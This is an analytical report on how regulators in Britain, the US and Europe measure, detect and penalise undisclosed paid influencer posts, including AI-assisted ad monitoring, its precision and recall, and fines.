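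*Characterising and Detecting Sponsored Influencer Posts on Instagram* (2020) reports that 57% of "macro" influencers had at least one hidden advert, but hidden adverts made up only 13% of the group's unlabelled posts. For "micro" influencers, the figures were 78% and 24%.

The same study's best-known number, 17.7%, is the share of *unlabelled posts* that software judged to be adverts, according to *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026). It can be mistaken for the share of adverts that lack a label, which can be very different. Ershov and colleagues estimate that on Twitter, 19% of unlabelled posts were adverts, while 96% of adverts were unlabelled.

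The choice of sample matters about as much as the choice of unit. In 2024 the ASA found lower compliance in both groups of accounts with a history of complaints than in its random group. This suggests that complaints help somewhat in finding offenders, but it also means that compliance among accounts a regulator already suspects is a poor guide to compliance among other accounts.

The evidence that the biggest influencers are the most careful about labelling paid posts is weak. The ASA found no significant difference by number of followers, and Gui and colleagues did not find that larger influencers complied more. Among affiliate videos uploaded to YouTube from 2018 on, 11% of those from channels with over a million subscribers clearly complied, compared with 17% of those from channels with 100,000 to a million.

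### Did British influencers improve?

The ASA warned against comparing the 35% and 57% labelling rates. The 35% comes from accounts with a history of complaints and the 57% from a random group, so some of the rise would have appeared even if no influencer had changed their behaviour. The Media Leader quoted Scott Guthrie, head of the Influencer Marketing Trade Body, calling the difference "a climb of 22 percentage points".

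It is fairer to compare the original 122 accounts in 2020 and 2024. Their labelling rate rose from 35% to 49%, which the ASA attributes partly to its own monitoring and action. This comparison has problems too. Staff did the 2020 checks by hand, while software did much of the sifting in 2024. The accounts also published about 8,300 Stories in the later three weeks, a third of the earlier number, so if the worst offenders had posted much less, the rate would have risen even if no account had changed its labelling habits. And accounts often attract complaints when their labelling is unusually poor, after which some will improve whether or not a regulator writes to them.

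Platform tools may also explain some of the rise in labelling between 2020 and 2024, if more British influencers switched on "Paid partnership". In 2024, 62% of videos from YouTube's Shopping programme, which adds an "Earns commission" label automatically, clearly complied, compared with 13% of affiliate videos in Sun and colleagues' general sample. Part of the gap exists because they counted the automatic label as compliant, and creators who join the programme may be more professional than the rest. The gap was still about 45 points after they balanced the samples by subject and channel size. Comparing the number of adequate labels that came from platform tags in each year could test whether the tools contributed to the rise.

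To isolate the effect of enforcement, Ershov and Mitchell (2021), in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, compared German influencers with similar ones in Spain. In October 2016 Germany's media authorities made clear that existing advertising rules applied to social media, and fines followed in 2017. Spain made no such change. The study matched about 600 German Instagram influencers with a similar number of Spanish ones by subject, activity and popularity, and compared how the two groups changed between 2014 and 2019. This comparison removes the effect of any trend common to both countries, such as a new Instagram feature.

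Before the German rules changed, influencers in the sample labelled about 5% of all their posts. The change raised this share by about 9 percentage points relative to Spain. This is good evidence that enforcement can work, and better than any for Britain, but German influencers faced fines, which the ASA cannot impose.

However, German influencers also published more adverts, and adverts made up a larger share of their unlabelled posts, by about 2 percentage points on most of Ershov and Mitchell's measures. They interpret this as a rise in hidden advertising, and suggest that labelling some adverts makes followers trust unlabelled posts more, which makes hidden adverts more valuable.

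It is less certain whether the number of hidden adverts rose, because fewer posts were unlabelled after the change. Of every 100 posts an influencer published, about 95 had no label before the change and about 86 had none afterwards. One of the four classifiers, the programs that judged whether a post was an advert, classed 27% of the unlabelled posts as adverts before the change and 29% afterwards, which is a fall from about 26 posts to about 25. Two other classifiers also give a slight fall, while the fourth gives a rise from 13 to 16. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the number of hidden adverts stayed about the same.

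On the same rough figures, the compliance rate still rose from 16% to 36% by the first classifier and from 28% to 47% by the fourth, because influencers published more labelled adverts. A regulator that judged its success by the compliance rate alone would have counted this as a large improvement, even though followers came across roughly as many hidden adverts as before.

Guidance seems to do less when there is little threat of punishment. The Federal Trade Commission issued advice for influencers in 2015, 2017 and 2019, but up to 2021 it had not fined any. On Twitter, the average brand left 98.4% of its adverts unlabelled in 2014 and 94.4% in 2021. The 2019 advice told influencers to put the label at the start of a post, and Ershov and colleagues estimate that only 9 of the 268 brands clearly moved it there. Those nine, which include Disney and the electronics chain Best Buy, also began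 to label a much larger share of their adverts.

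## How do regulators find content that should carry a label and does not?

Estimates of the compliance rate cover many posts, but to act, a regulator has to establish that a brand paid for a particular post and that the post lacks an adequate label. Anyone can check the label by looking at the post, but the payment is usually not visible, and regulators' methods differ mainly in how they find out about it.

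### Complaints

In 2025 the ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 adverts across all advertising rules, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. The ASA reported in its study of British influencers that complaints about influencers' adverts rose from 1,969 in 2019 to 3,566 in 2024, when they made up a tenth of all complaints, and that 71% of them concerned Instagram.

Complaints cost little to collect but, as with paid stories on television, they expose an unlabelled post only when somebody happens to know something the post leaves out. For example, a follower may remember that the woman praising a face cream appeared in the brand's campaign last month.

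The ASA's data give a rough idea of how many breaches complaints miss. About 9% of the content that staff checked from accounts in the random group was unlabelled or badly labelled advertising. The ASA had captured 31,998 pieces of content from those accounts, mostly over three months. If the checked pieces were typical, the accounts published about 2,800 breaches in that time. That is four-fifths of the number of complaints the ASA received about all British influencers in the year, and some of those complaints did not point to a breach.

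Complaints also arrive late. Instagram Stories, which disappear after a day, made up 83% of what the ASA captured in the exercise. British broadcasters must keep recordings for weeks in case somebody complains, but influencers do not have to, so a complaint about a Story is of little use unless the complainant took a screenshot.

### Checking by hand

Inspectors can also read social media accounts themselves, as they did in the European sweep. Consumer groups do this too, as Verbraucherzentrale Bayern did for its *Marktcheck Influencer* (2025).

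Human reviewers are good at noticing when a label is vague or hidden behind a "more" button, and they can follow links from one page to another. In its 2025 check of travel content, the ASA found that 50 of the 143 adverts by travel influencers led to blogs containing affiliate links that the influencers had not disclosed upfront. An inspector who looked only at the Instagram post would have missed those links.

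Inspectors are less good at finding payments, because they depend on clues left in public. The ASA lists the clues its staff use:

- a personalised discount code or an affiliate link
- an earlier post or profile that mentions a relationship with the brand
- wording such as "I've teamed up with", along with a tag for a brand known to use influencers
- a version of the same content that carries a label elsewhere
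- a presentation that mentions only the product's good points

An influencer who takes a flat fee, uses no code or link and adds a mild criticism leaves none of these signs. Staff would probably class the post as an ordinary recommendation and leave it out of the count. This is another reason to think the ASA's 57% compliance rate is somewhat too high.

### The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system

The ASA has moved a lot of its effort from answering complaints to searching for breaches itself. In 2012 it spent 5% of its regulatory resources on proactive work and 67% on complaints. By the end of 2025 it spent 45% on proactive work and 38% on complaints, according to ASA and CAP. Most of its proactive projects now use software called the Active Ad Monitoring system, which scanned 28 million adverts in 2024 and nearly 60 million in 2025.

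The ASA's monitoring system first captures adverts from social media, search engines and websites, using public sources, the ASA's own tools and other companies' data, according to an ASA briefing note (2025). AI models then filter the adverts for a particular topic or a likely breach. Each week the system gives staff a list of adverts and explains the possible problem with each. Staff decide whether an advert breaks the rules and contact the advertiser or the platform, and the ASA feeds what they learn back into the system. People make the final judgement because AI "cannot make the careful judgements" that regulation needs, according to the ASA's current description, *Active Ad Monitoring system*.

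In 2025 the system supported 36 projects, and 22,383 adverts were changed or removed as a result of all the ASA's work. In 2024 the system identified 94% of the 33,903 adverts that advertisers amended or withdrew, according to Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads* (2025). Most of those 2024 adverts involved claims on companies' own websites or social media accounts, where readers can already tell who is speaking.

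The headline volumes therefore provide little information about disclosure labels. The ASA's influencer study captured 52,239 pieces of content, about 0.2% of the 28 million adverts the system scanned that year. The AI model only picked out likely adverts, and staff judged the labels. About 38% of what the model passed on was advertising, and only one piece in six was a breach.

The ASA has published accuracy figures for a different task, finding adverts that break its alcohol rules. For its *Pulse Report* (2025), it collected about 6,000 online adverts for alcohol and related products. It gave a large language model the rules, examples of past rulings and the principles its experts apply, and asked it to flag likely breaches. Staff reviewed every flagged advert and a sample of the rest to estimate how many breaches the model had missed. Precision was about 40% and recall about 65%.

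About 4% of adverts for alcoholic drinks were likely breaches or borderline. If that share held for all 6,000, there were about 240 problem adverts, of which the model would have caught 156 and missed 84. At 40% precision, it would have flagged about 390 adverts, 234 of them false alarms. Those false alarms were only about 4% of the adverts with nothing wrong, but they still outnumbered the correct flags.

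The model did best on clear-cut rules. Adverts for alcohol-free drinks must state the product's alcohol content, and nearly half of those the ASA assessed had a possible problem, almost always because that figure was missing or unclear. A missing alcohol figure is much easier to find than a missing "AD" label, because the advert itself shows that it is for an alcohol-free drink and so needs the figure, while a holiday photograph does not show whether the hotel paid for it.

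### Why rare breaches swamp a good detector

Precision depends on how common breaches are as well as on how good the software is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of other posts, which is slightly better than the software Ershov and colleagues trained to find hidden adverts on Twitter.

Now suppose the regulator runs the detector over 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are breaches. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 breaches, but also 5% of the other 990,000 posts, or 49,500. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged posts are breaches, so precision is about 15%. If an inspector needs two minutes for each flag, checking them all takes 1,950 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

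In general, if *b* is the share of posts that are breaches, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of other posts that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is 20%, the same detector has a precision of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. If *b* stays at 1%, better software that cuts false flags from 5% to 1% raises precision only to 48%.

A regulator can raise *b* by checking only accounts and sectors with a bad record, but it then misses breaches elsewhere. Suppose it picks 20,000 of the million posts this way, and 20% of them are breaches. The detector flags 3,600 of these 4,000 breaches and 800 other posts, so inspectors have 4,400 flags to check instead of 58,500. However, the other 6,000 breaches are outside the sample, so the regulator finds only 36% of all breaches, down from 90%.

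The ASA's figures show how much targeting can change *b*. Breaches made up about 9% of the content checked in its random group and about 42% of the 531 posts in its travel check. The imaginary detector would have a precision of about 64% on the random group and 93% on the travel posts. Part of the difference arises because the ASA curated the travel sample, which probably removed many posts that were obviously not adverts.

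At the other extreme, the ASA monitored about 140,000 adverts after its 2023 rulings on airlines' environmental claims and found five clear breaches. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of adverts would have raised about 7,000 false alarms.

Sometimes a simple filter is enough. For *Environmental claims in travel agent ads*, the ASA filtered 362,000 adverts and found only 319 that made any environmental claim. That was few enough for staff to read every one, and about two-thirds were likely breaches. The filter worked because the words that trigger the rule appear in the advert. A regulator looking for hidden payments can filter for discount codes and affiliate links in the same way, but not for a fee that the post doesn't mention.

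### Monitoring in Germany and South Korea

Germany's 14 state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasters and online media, share a search tool called KIVI. The Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, which commissioned KIVI, reports in *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech* that the tool monitors more than 10,000 public social media profiles and websites a day.

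KIVI collects the text of web pages and, when it finds something suspicious, follows the links from that page, according to a document of the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, a state parliament. It searches for keywords and also analyses pictures and videos. It does not enter closed groups, according to Thüringer Landtag's *Thüringer Landesmedienanstalt und Nutzung von KIVI* (2026). Staff check each hit and pass confirmed ones to lawyers. Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht* (2026), an official reply to a member of Berlin's parliament, explains that the authorities keep the keywords secret so that publishers can't avoid them. Influencers who knew which phrases would attract an inspector would have the same incentive to avoid them.

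The media authorities say KIVI has found about 130,840 potential breaches, a press figure repeated in Wagner's question to the North Rhine-Westphalian parliament, *Landesmedienanstalten durchsuchen Internet mit KI-Tool und leiten Ergebnisse an den Verfassungsschutz weiter* (2026). Far fewer cases reach prosecutors. Thuringia's authority sent them 16 that KIVI had found, all in 2022 and 2023, according to Thüringer Landtag's *„Künstliche Intelligenz vigilare“ (KIVI)* (2026). Bavaria's authority, the BLM, sent 51 cases of suspected criminal hate posts in 2025 and said KIVI had found a large part of that year's possibly criminal cases.

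These numbers don't measure KIVI's precision, because a post can break media law without being a crime, and authorities can ask a platform to remove it without involving a prosecutor. Calculating precision would require the number of hits that staff confirmed, but the authority for Berlin and Brandenburg told the Berlin government that it keeps no such breakdown.

KIVI's owner describes it as a tool for finding hate speech, violence, pornography and other material harmful to children, and doesn't mention advertising labels. Such material is easier to detect than a missing label, because a banned symbol or a pornographic picture on an open website is itself most of the evidence. The authorities could add "discount code" to the keyword list, but they would then face the same difficulty as the ASA's staff.

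South Korea's Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, searches specifically for hidden endorsements, known in Korea as "back advertising". It found about 26,000 suspect posts in 2023 and about 22,000 in 2024, on services including Instagram and the blogs of the Korean portal Naver. Advertisers and influencers corrected more posts than the commission found, about 29,800 in 2023 and about 26,000 in 2024, apparently because they also corrected similar posts after the commission contacted them.

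Those totals can't show whether hidden advertising became rarer, since they depend on how many posts the commission examined and where it looked. They also include many posts that disclosed the payment, but in unclear words or where few readers would see it. These breaches are the easiest to prove because the influencer has admitted to being paid. A regulator that counts cases will therefore tend to find more influencers who disclosed payments carelessly than influencers who hid them.

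### Contracts and payment records

The best evidence of a payment is the record of it, such as the contract template that Ofcom examined in the Brit Asia Awards case. Online, a regulator can use one brand's records to find many unlabelled paid posts.

In 2015 the American retailer Lord & Taylor gave 50 fashion influencers the same dress and paid them between $1,000 and $4,000 each to post an Instagram picture of themselves wearing it. The contracts required them to tag the company and use a campaign hashtag, but did not require them to disclose the payment, according to the Federal Trade Commission's 2016 case against the company. Someone who saw one of the pictures might have thought the influencer simply liked the dress, but a regulator with the contracts has a list of the 50 people and knows what to look for.

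However, a regulator normally has to suspect a brand before asking for its records, and it needs legal power to get them if the brand refuses. As an industry body, the ASA can ask for evidence but can't compel anyone to provide it. Records are also weakest for the most casual deals, such as a free dinner offered in a private message, and a brand based abroad may ignore the request.

As with broadcasters, a random check of such records would give a compliance rate. A regulator with the necessary powers could pick 100 brands at random, require each to list every influencer it had paid or given goods to in the past month, and look up the posts. It could also check what share of the unlabelled posts its software had flagged, which would measure the software's recall. Brands might leave some deals off the list, but a false answer to an official demand is more serious than a missing label.

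### Retouched photographs

Labels on retouched photographs are the closest precedent for labels on AI-generated content, because they disclose how the picture was made. Israel, France and Norway require these labels on some commercial images of people's bodies.

Israel's law, passed in 2012 and in effect from the following year, requires any advert that uses editing to make a model look thinner to carry a notice covering at least 7% of its area. The French rule, in force since October 2017, covers commercial photographs in which software has made a model's figure thinner or fuller. Norway's rule, which dates from July 2022 and applies to influencers as well as companies, covers changes to a body's shape, size or skin, including those made with a phone filter. An advertiser who removes a spot from a model's face therefore needs a label in Norway but not in France.

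An inspector can't reliably tell from a finished advert whether somebody edited it. Clumsy editing may bend a door frame behind a narrowed waist, but competent retouchers avoid that. Comparing the advert with other pictures of the same model helps a little, although pose, lighting and lens also change how a body looks. The ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026) deals with a similar problem, since a picture alone can't establish a person's age. Its software picked out 4,841 adverts containing faces and flagged people who might be under 30, a deliberately broad criterion. Staff then assessed whether those people seemed to be, or actually were, under 25.

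To check whether a photograph was retouched, a regulator could ask for the original file, which the photographer usually has after a professional shoot. It could also ask the advertiser for any emails telling the retoucher what to change. French advertisers are also responsible for photographs they buy from others, which gives them a reason to ask their suppliers about retouching. Just before the French rule took effect, the picture agency Getty Images stopped accepting commercial pictures in which someone had altered a model's body shape. Checking is harder if a filter reshapes a face while an influencer's phone is recording, because an unaltered original may never have existed.

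Few if any penalties seem to have become public under the Israeli, French and Norwegian laws. Israel's law carries no criminal penalty and relies on people bringing civil claims. France allows fines of €37,500, or up to 30% of what the advertiser spent on the advert, and in Norway the consumer authority enforces the rule. Advertisers may have complied, they may have stopped altering bodies, as Getty's decision would encourage, or authorities may have had no practical way to find offenders. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without a count of how many adverts needed the notice.

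Labels on retouched pictures have done little to protect viewers. In an early experiment, Slater, Tiggemann and colleagues (2012) found that women who saw fashion pictures with warning labels were less dissatisfied with their bodies than women who saw the pictures without labels. Most later studies did not find this effect, and a review by Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers (2020) that pooled the experiments found no overall benefit to body image. A woman can know that a picture is retouched and still compare herself with it. These experiments tested how viewers react to labels, but not whether the laws led advertisers to retouch less, which may be the more useful effect.

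In 2023 France extended the idea to influencers, requiring them to mark promotional pictures of faces or figures as "images retouchées" if somebody had altered them and as "images virtuelles" if AI had produced them. It is harder to prove that the second label is missing, because a wholly generated picture has no original to compare it with. An inspector might show that the person in it doesn't exist, or get records from the company whose AI system made it. Otherwise the evidence has to come from a watermark or signed metadata in the file, if the AI system added one and nobody has removed it.

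It is easier to prove that a post was paid for than that a picture was altered or generated, because payments leave records with both the brand and the influencer, who have to keep accounts for tax. People who alter or generate a picture usually have no such reason to keep a record of it. A law can require labels on both kinds of content, but for altered or generated pictures it also has to ensure that some evidence exists.

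## What happens to those who leave the label off?

Most people a regulator catches with an unlabelled advert get a letter and no penalty. Authorities usually start with guidance and warnings, and reserve public naming, formal promises, fines and criminal charges for those who continue or do serious harm. France's consumer authority, the DGCCRF, issued 17,471 warnings and 9,561 orders to comply in 2025, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025*. It also imposed 2,856 fines, reached 1,961 settlements and sent 3,412 files to prosecutors, so the milder measures outnumbered the harsher ones by more than three to one. These totals cover every trade the DGCCRF polices, and influencers are presumably a tiny part of them.

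### Guidance and warning letters

The cheapest step for regulators is to explain the rules. The ASA and the CMA have joint guidance that covers gifts, affiliate links and discount codes as well as paid posts. RPC notes that influencers who rely on a platform's own label can still break the rules if people can't easily see it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) moved from advice to a formal case within months in 2017. It sent "educational" letters in April, according to Citeline's *FTC Takes First Enforcement Action Against Social Media Influencers*. In September it sent warning letters to 21 people with large Instagram followings, including Lindsay Lohan and Naomi Campbell, according to Digiday's *How the FTC is cracking down on deceptive influencer marketing*. That month it also settled with Trevor Martin and Thomas Cassell, who had promoted the gambling site CSGO Lotto without saying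 they owned it. This was the FTC's first settlement with individual influencers, according to ZwillGen's *Individual Influencers Settle with the FTC over Undisclosed Endorsements* (2017). The two men paid no fine but agreed to disclose such connections in future.

In November 2023 the FTC wrote to two trade associations and a dozen influencers about posts on sugar and the sweetener aspartame. Some of the posts had no label, and others had one that staff thought was unclear or easy to miss. The FTC warned the recipients that they could face civil penalties of up to $50,120 per violation. It asked them to reply within 15 business days, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies and Influencers Over Disclosures in Posts*.

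Such a letter has legal weight because it makes it hard for the recipient to deny knowing that the FTC had already found the practice unlawful. The FTC generally can't fine someone for a first deceptive advert, but it can seek a penalty from those who had this knowledge.

In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies under a newer rule on fake reviews and reviews by insiders who hide their connection to the company. It did not name the companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the letters worked.

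### Public naming

When the ASA makes a formal ruling, it publishes the decision and tells the influencer and the brand to label such adverts in future. Most of its rulings on influencers date from 2021 to 2024, according to Shoosmiths' *New ASA research on influencer marketing*. In *When likes go rogue*, Antoniou analysed these rulings and found long-standing failures to follow established rules. But the rulings mostly concern posts that somebody complained about, so they don't show how common such failures are.

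In June 2021 the ASA began listing on its website influencers who had refused to promise clear labels or had broken that promise. The ASA said each name would stay there for three months while staff made spot checks. That summer it added five former contestants from the dating show *Love Island*.

Some influencers still did not disclose paid posts after they were put on the list. In January 2022 the ASA bought Instagram adverts about six of them, five from *Love Island*. The six had 4.8 million followers between them, according to City AM's *UK advertising watchdog escalates sanctions against social media influencers*. Each advert named the influencer and warned that brands may have paid for the products they recommended, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *ASA escalates sanctions against six Instagram influencers*.

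In February 2026 the ASA's *Non-compliant social media influencers* listed three people, and the ASA had removed 25 others because their labelling had improved. That makes about 28 people in nearly five years, while the ASA received 3,566 complaints about influencers' adverts in 2024 alone. It is encouraging that nine in ten of the people listed eventually improved, although they knew that staff were watching them. Two of the remaining three had been listed since July 2025, more than twice the original three months.

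### Promises, fines and criminal charges

Until April 2025 the CMA could not fine a business for breaking consumer law. Its cases typically ended in promises to change, called undertakings, with no penalty for past conduct, according to Mondaq's *£4.2m fine on AA shows CMA means business*. In January 2019, for example, 16 British celebrities, including the singer Ellie Goulding, promised to say clearly when a brand had paid them or given them something.

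The CMA can now decide for itself that a business has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its turnover. In its first year with this power, it opened 14 investigations, sent 157 advisory and warning letters and imposed £4.7 million in fines, according to Gordons' *CMA reflects on its launch of direct consumer enforcement* (2026). It fined the AA £4.2 million and Euro Car Parks, which had not answered a request for information, £473,000.

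None of the fines the CMA issued under its new consumer powers up to early July 2026 seems to have concerned a missing advertising label. They were for fees revealed late in a purchase, charges that customers had to opt out of, and ignored requests for information, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026). The CMA's first priorities included aggressive selling to vulnerable people, hidden fees and false information, according to Gibson Dunn's *UK CMA New Consumer Protection Regime Starts to Show Its Teeth* (2026). These practices probably cost consumers more than missing labels do, so the CMA may not act against influencers until later.

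Several European authorities have fined influencers. In 2017 a German media authority fined the fitness YouTuber Uwe Schüder, known as Flying Uwe, €10,500. Hoogenraad & Haak's *DMA issues first fine to TikTok vlogger for surreptitious advertising* reports that the Dutch media regulator fined Rhodé Kok just over €6,000 for several TikTok videos, its first fine on a vlogger since it began supervising large accounts in July 2022.

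Italy's competition authority settles some cases with promises and others with fines. In July 2024 it opened cases against six people who sold advice on making easy money and had not labelled their posts as advertising. In June 2025 it fined Luca De Stefani €60,000 and Michele Leka €5,000, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *Influencer marketing*. The other four promised to use advertising labels, stop promising easy profits and remove fake followers, and the authority closed their cases without finding a breach. It had already resolved four more cases informally. De Stefani's fine also covered unverifiable claims and fake followers, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for a missing label alone.

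Poland's consumer authority, UOKiK, first fined influencers for not answering its questions. In 2022 it fined six of them a total of almost 140,000 zloty, or about €30,000, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish consumer watchdog fines influencers for failing to cooperate in advertising investigation* (2022).

The following year UOKiK fined people for the hidden adverts themselves. In *Decyzja Nr RBG-9/2023* (2023) it fined the supplement maker Olimp Laboratories 5,016,236 zloty, about €1.1 million, for paying influencers whose posts did not make the payment clear. It also fined three athletes who had promoted Olimp's products on Instagram. The pole vaulter Piotr Lisek had to pay 23,042 zloty under *Decyzja Nr RBG-6/2023* (2023), the fitness trainer Katarzyna Dziurska 16,908 under *Decyzja Nr RBG-7/2023* (2023) and the bodybuilder Katarzyna Oleśkiewicz-Szuba 5,000 under *Decyzja Nr RBG-8/2023*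 (2023). UOKiK ordered all four to keep a notice of the breach on Instagram for three months.

The athletes' fines averaged about 15,000 zloty, while the earlier fines for not cooperating averaged about 23,000. UOKiK has good reason to be strict about cooperation, because it needs the contracts to prove that a post was paid for.

Hiding an advert can also be a crime. Under a French law of June 2023, influencers who conceal the commercial purpose of a post risk up to two years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Offenders can also settle, as the television personality Nabilla Benattia-Vergara did in 2021, when she paid €20,000 to end a case about Snapchat posts in which she had promoted a financial training service without saying she was paid. The DGCCRF reported in *Marketing d'influence* (2023) that six in ten of the roughly 60 influencers it had singled out since 2021 were breaking advertising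 or consumer rules. It responded with several proceedings, some to warn people and others to punish them. Criminal convictions for a missing label alone seem to be very rare.

### The 358 influencers from the European sweep

The European sweep of 2024 marked 358 of the 576 influencers it checked, or 62%, for further investigation. The Commission said national authorities would contact them and ask them to follow the rules, and could take enforcement action if necessary.

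Since then, neither the Commission nor the national authorities appear to have published how many of the 358 received a letter, improved their labels or paid a fine. The Commission did not publish their names either, so nobody outside the authorities can match them to later cases such as those in Italy. Checking the same accounts again would have cost less than the original sweep and shown whether being contacted by an authority changes what influencers do.

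### When a fine outweighs the gain

Suppose an influencer weighs up whether to leave a label off. Let *G* be the gain from hiding the advert, *F* the fine and *p* the probability of having to pay it. The fine outweighs the gain only if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

If *G* is €500 and *F* is €10,000, the probability has to be above 500 / 10,000, or 5%, for hiding the advert to lose money on average. At 4%, the expected fine is €400, which is less than the €500 gain.

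Some of the actual fines would need a much higher probability.

| Who was fined | Fine | Probability needed to outweigh a €500 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Uwe Schüder, Germany | €10,500 | 4.8% |
| Rhodé Kok, Netherlands | Just over €6,000 | About 8% |
| Piotr Lisek, Poland | About €5,100 | About 10% |
| Katarzyna Dziurska, Poland | About €3,800 | About 13% |
| Katarzyna Oleśkiewicz-Szuba, Poland | About €1,100 | About 45% |

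Being caught also doesn't always lead to a fine. In American broadcasting, the FCC took enforcement action in only 6% of the sponsorship cases it opened. If a regulator found half of all hidden adverts and fined those responsible for 6% of the ones it found, only 3% of hidden adverts would lead to a fine, which is too few for a €10,000 fine to be much of a deterrent.

A fine deters less when it covers many posts. The 212 randomly chosen accounts in the ASA's 2024 study probably published about 2,800 unlabelled or badly labelled adverts in three months, or about 53 a year each. At €500 a post, each account would gain about €26,000 a year. A single fine of €10,000 would not outweigh that gain even if it were certain. UOKiK's case against Dziurska covered posts from 2015 to 2022, and at €500 a post her fine would cancel out the gain from seven of them.

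A regulator can make the fine grow with the number of breaches, as the FCC did when it multiplied $4,000 by Sinclair's 1,723 violations. The FTC's maximum of $50,120 also applies to each violation. Polish law instead caps the fine at 10% of the business's turnover, according to Bird & Bird's *Polish regulator zeros in on influencers*.

However, €500 may be far too high for *G*. An influencer who is paid €500 for a post would usually earn the same fee with a label, so the gain from leaving it off is only the extra fee or commission, if any, that comes from the post looking sincere. Centerdata's *Literatuuronderzoek sponsorvermeldingen door influencers* (2024), a Dutch research review, reports that labels can even make followers more inclined to buy. If the gain is €50, a €10,000 fine needs only a 0.5% chance of being imposed to offset it.

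Influencers may care more about followers' dislike of adverts than about sales, and some people surely overestimate how much a label hurts them. But if the gain from leaving the label off really is small, hidden adverts are harder to explain as a calculated choice.

### Ignorance or calculation?

Regulators often assume that most influencers mean well. Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, said when the naming page opened that "we prefer to work with influencers and brands" to help them keep the rules. On this view, most breaches come from ignorance, and clear advice or an easy labelling tool will prevent more breaches than fines.

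The Polish cases partly support this. Olimp argued that the industry had no uniform standard at the time, and that a trade association's guide from October 2021 listed suitable labels but not unsuitable ones. UOKiK published its own recommendations in September 2022, two months after it opened the cases. Lisek said he had thought it was enough to tag his sponsor and use hashtags that referred to the brand. Dziurska had followed Olimp's November 2021 instruction to use the tag "#olimpad". UOKiK objected to "ad" because many Polish readers would not understand it.

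Other details are harder to explain by ignorance. While under contract to Olimp, Oleśkiewicz-Szuba posted a picture of its protein powder and wrote that she had ordered only one, so as not to be tempted by more. Even someone who didn't know which hashtag to use could have avoided suggesting she was an ordinary customer. Olimp's instruction about "#olimpad" also came two months after UOKiK publicly criticised "#ad" as unclear.

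UOKiK says all four had stopped the practice between November 2022 and January 2023, at least seven months before it fined them. Other Polish influencers began adding tags such as "#ad" once they learned of the proceedings, according to Bird & Bird's *The Polish Office of Competition and Consumer Protection has fined six influencers*. This suggests that an open case can change behaviour before any fine. It doesn't show that advice alone would have worked, because a case carries the threat of a fine.

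A better test of the ignorance view is what people do after a regulator tells them the rules. The ASA put the 122 British accounts from its first exercise on notice in 2021. Three years later, only 49% of their adverts had an adequate label, up from 35%. If ignorance had been the main problem, the rate should have risen much further. Influencers may forget, or misjudge borderline cases such as gifts, but that hardly explains why half of these adverts lacked an adequate label.

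Repeat cases also turn up in Belgium. In January 2026 the Flemish media regulator, the VRM, re-examined videos by the influencers Gaetan Likile and Tiany Kiriloff because there were signs that their adverts were again hard to recognise. It had found this problem in Likile's videos in March 2024. Signs of a repeat aren't proof, and a regulator that rechecks earlier offenders will find more repeats than one that doesn't. Still, both influencers had already had the rules explained to them in a formal decision.

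Few before-and-after figures exist. *Influencer marketing* (Vittadini and Guggino, 2026) reports that the Italian advertising self-regulator IAP and the Catholic University in Milan checked 11,571 adverts by 343 beauty influencers in 2025. They found that 70% followed the rules, about the same as in 2024, so a year of self-regulation did not raise the rate, though it was already fairly high.

In France, *Influence et réseaux sociaux* (Delaporte and Vojetta, 2026), a report to the government, calls the record of the 2023 law positive overall, especially on the transparency of advertising. But Delaporte and Vojetta are the two politicians who sponsored that law, and they also found that the regulators still lack staff, technical tools and legal powers, including for collecting posts automatically. If so, part of any improvement may have come from the law's clarity and the publicity around it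 rather than from enforcement.

The best evidence for fines is still Ershov and Mitchell's German comparison, although enforcement there seems to have increased labelled adverts without reducing hidden ones.

The best evidence that easy tools work is the high compliance rate in YouTube's Shopping programme. YouTube can label those videos automatically because it knows that the creator earns a commission, but no platform can do this for a fee that a brand pays directly to an influencer. A tag that the influencer has to switch on only helps those who want to comply. Some tags also give too little information. According to Perkins Coie, the FTC advises against relying only on Instagram's "Paid partnership" tool because it doesn't show who paid.

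The evidence suggests that advice is enough to get some influencers, perhaps many, to label their adverts, but that a substantial group keeps hiding them until they face a tougher response. A regulator could estimate the size of that group by checking everyone it has warned six months later and publishing the share who still hide adverts. It could also write to a random half of the offenders straight away and to the rest later, to separate the letter's effect from improvements that would have happened anyway.

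### Who is punished

Creators usually take the blame in public, but brands often receive larger fines. The ASA's list contains only influencers, although it said in 2021 that it would also look to act against brands that repeatedly failed to label adverts. In the Polish cases, Olimp paid 99% of the total fines, and the three athletes shared the remaining 1%.

It makes sense to fine the brand, because it holds the contracts, can afford a larger fine, and tells dozens of influencers what to write. A brand that fears a fine will also check its influencers' posts, which a regulator can't do at the same scale. An influencer who depends on a sponsor may not be free to choose the label. Lisek told UOKiK that he sometimes couldn't tag a post as a joint publication because Olimp had not accepted it.

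Agencies often arrange the deals, and under Polish law they can face sanctions too. The Italian competition authority reached them through the pasta maker Barilla, which promised contract clauses that require agencies to monitor influencers and penalise those that don't, according to GALA's *The Italian Competition Authority closes first case on micro-influencer marketing*. The influencers in that case promised to label gifts as well as paid posts. The authority has also opened a case against Meta and the influencer Asia Valente, with Meta accused of not taking suitable steps to prevent potentially misleading posts on Instagram, according to Creatori di Futuro's *Antitrust, istruttoria su Instagram e influencer Asia Valente*.

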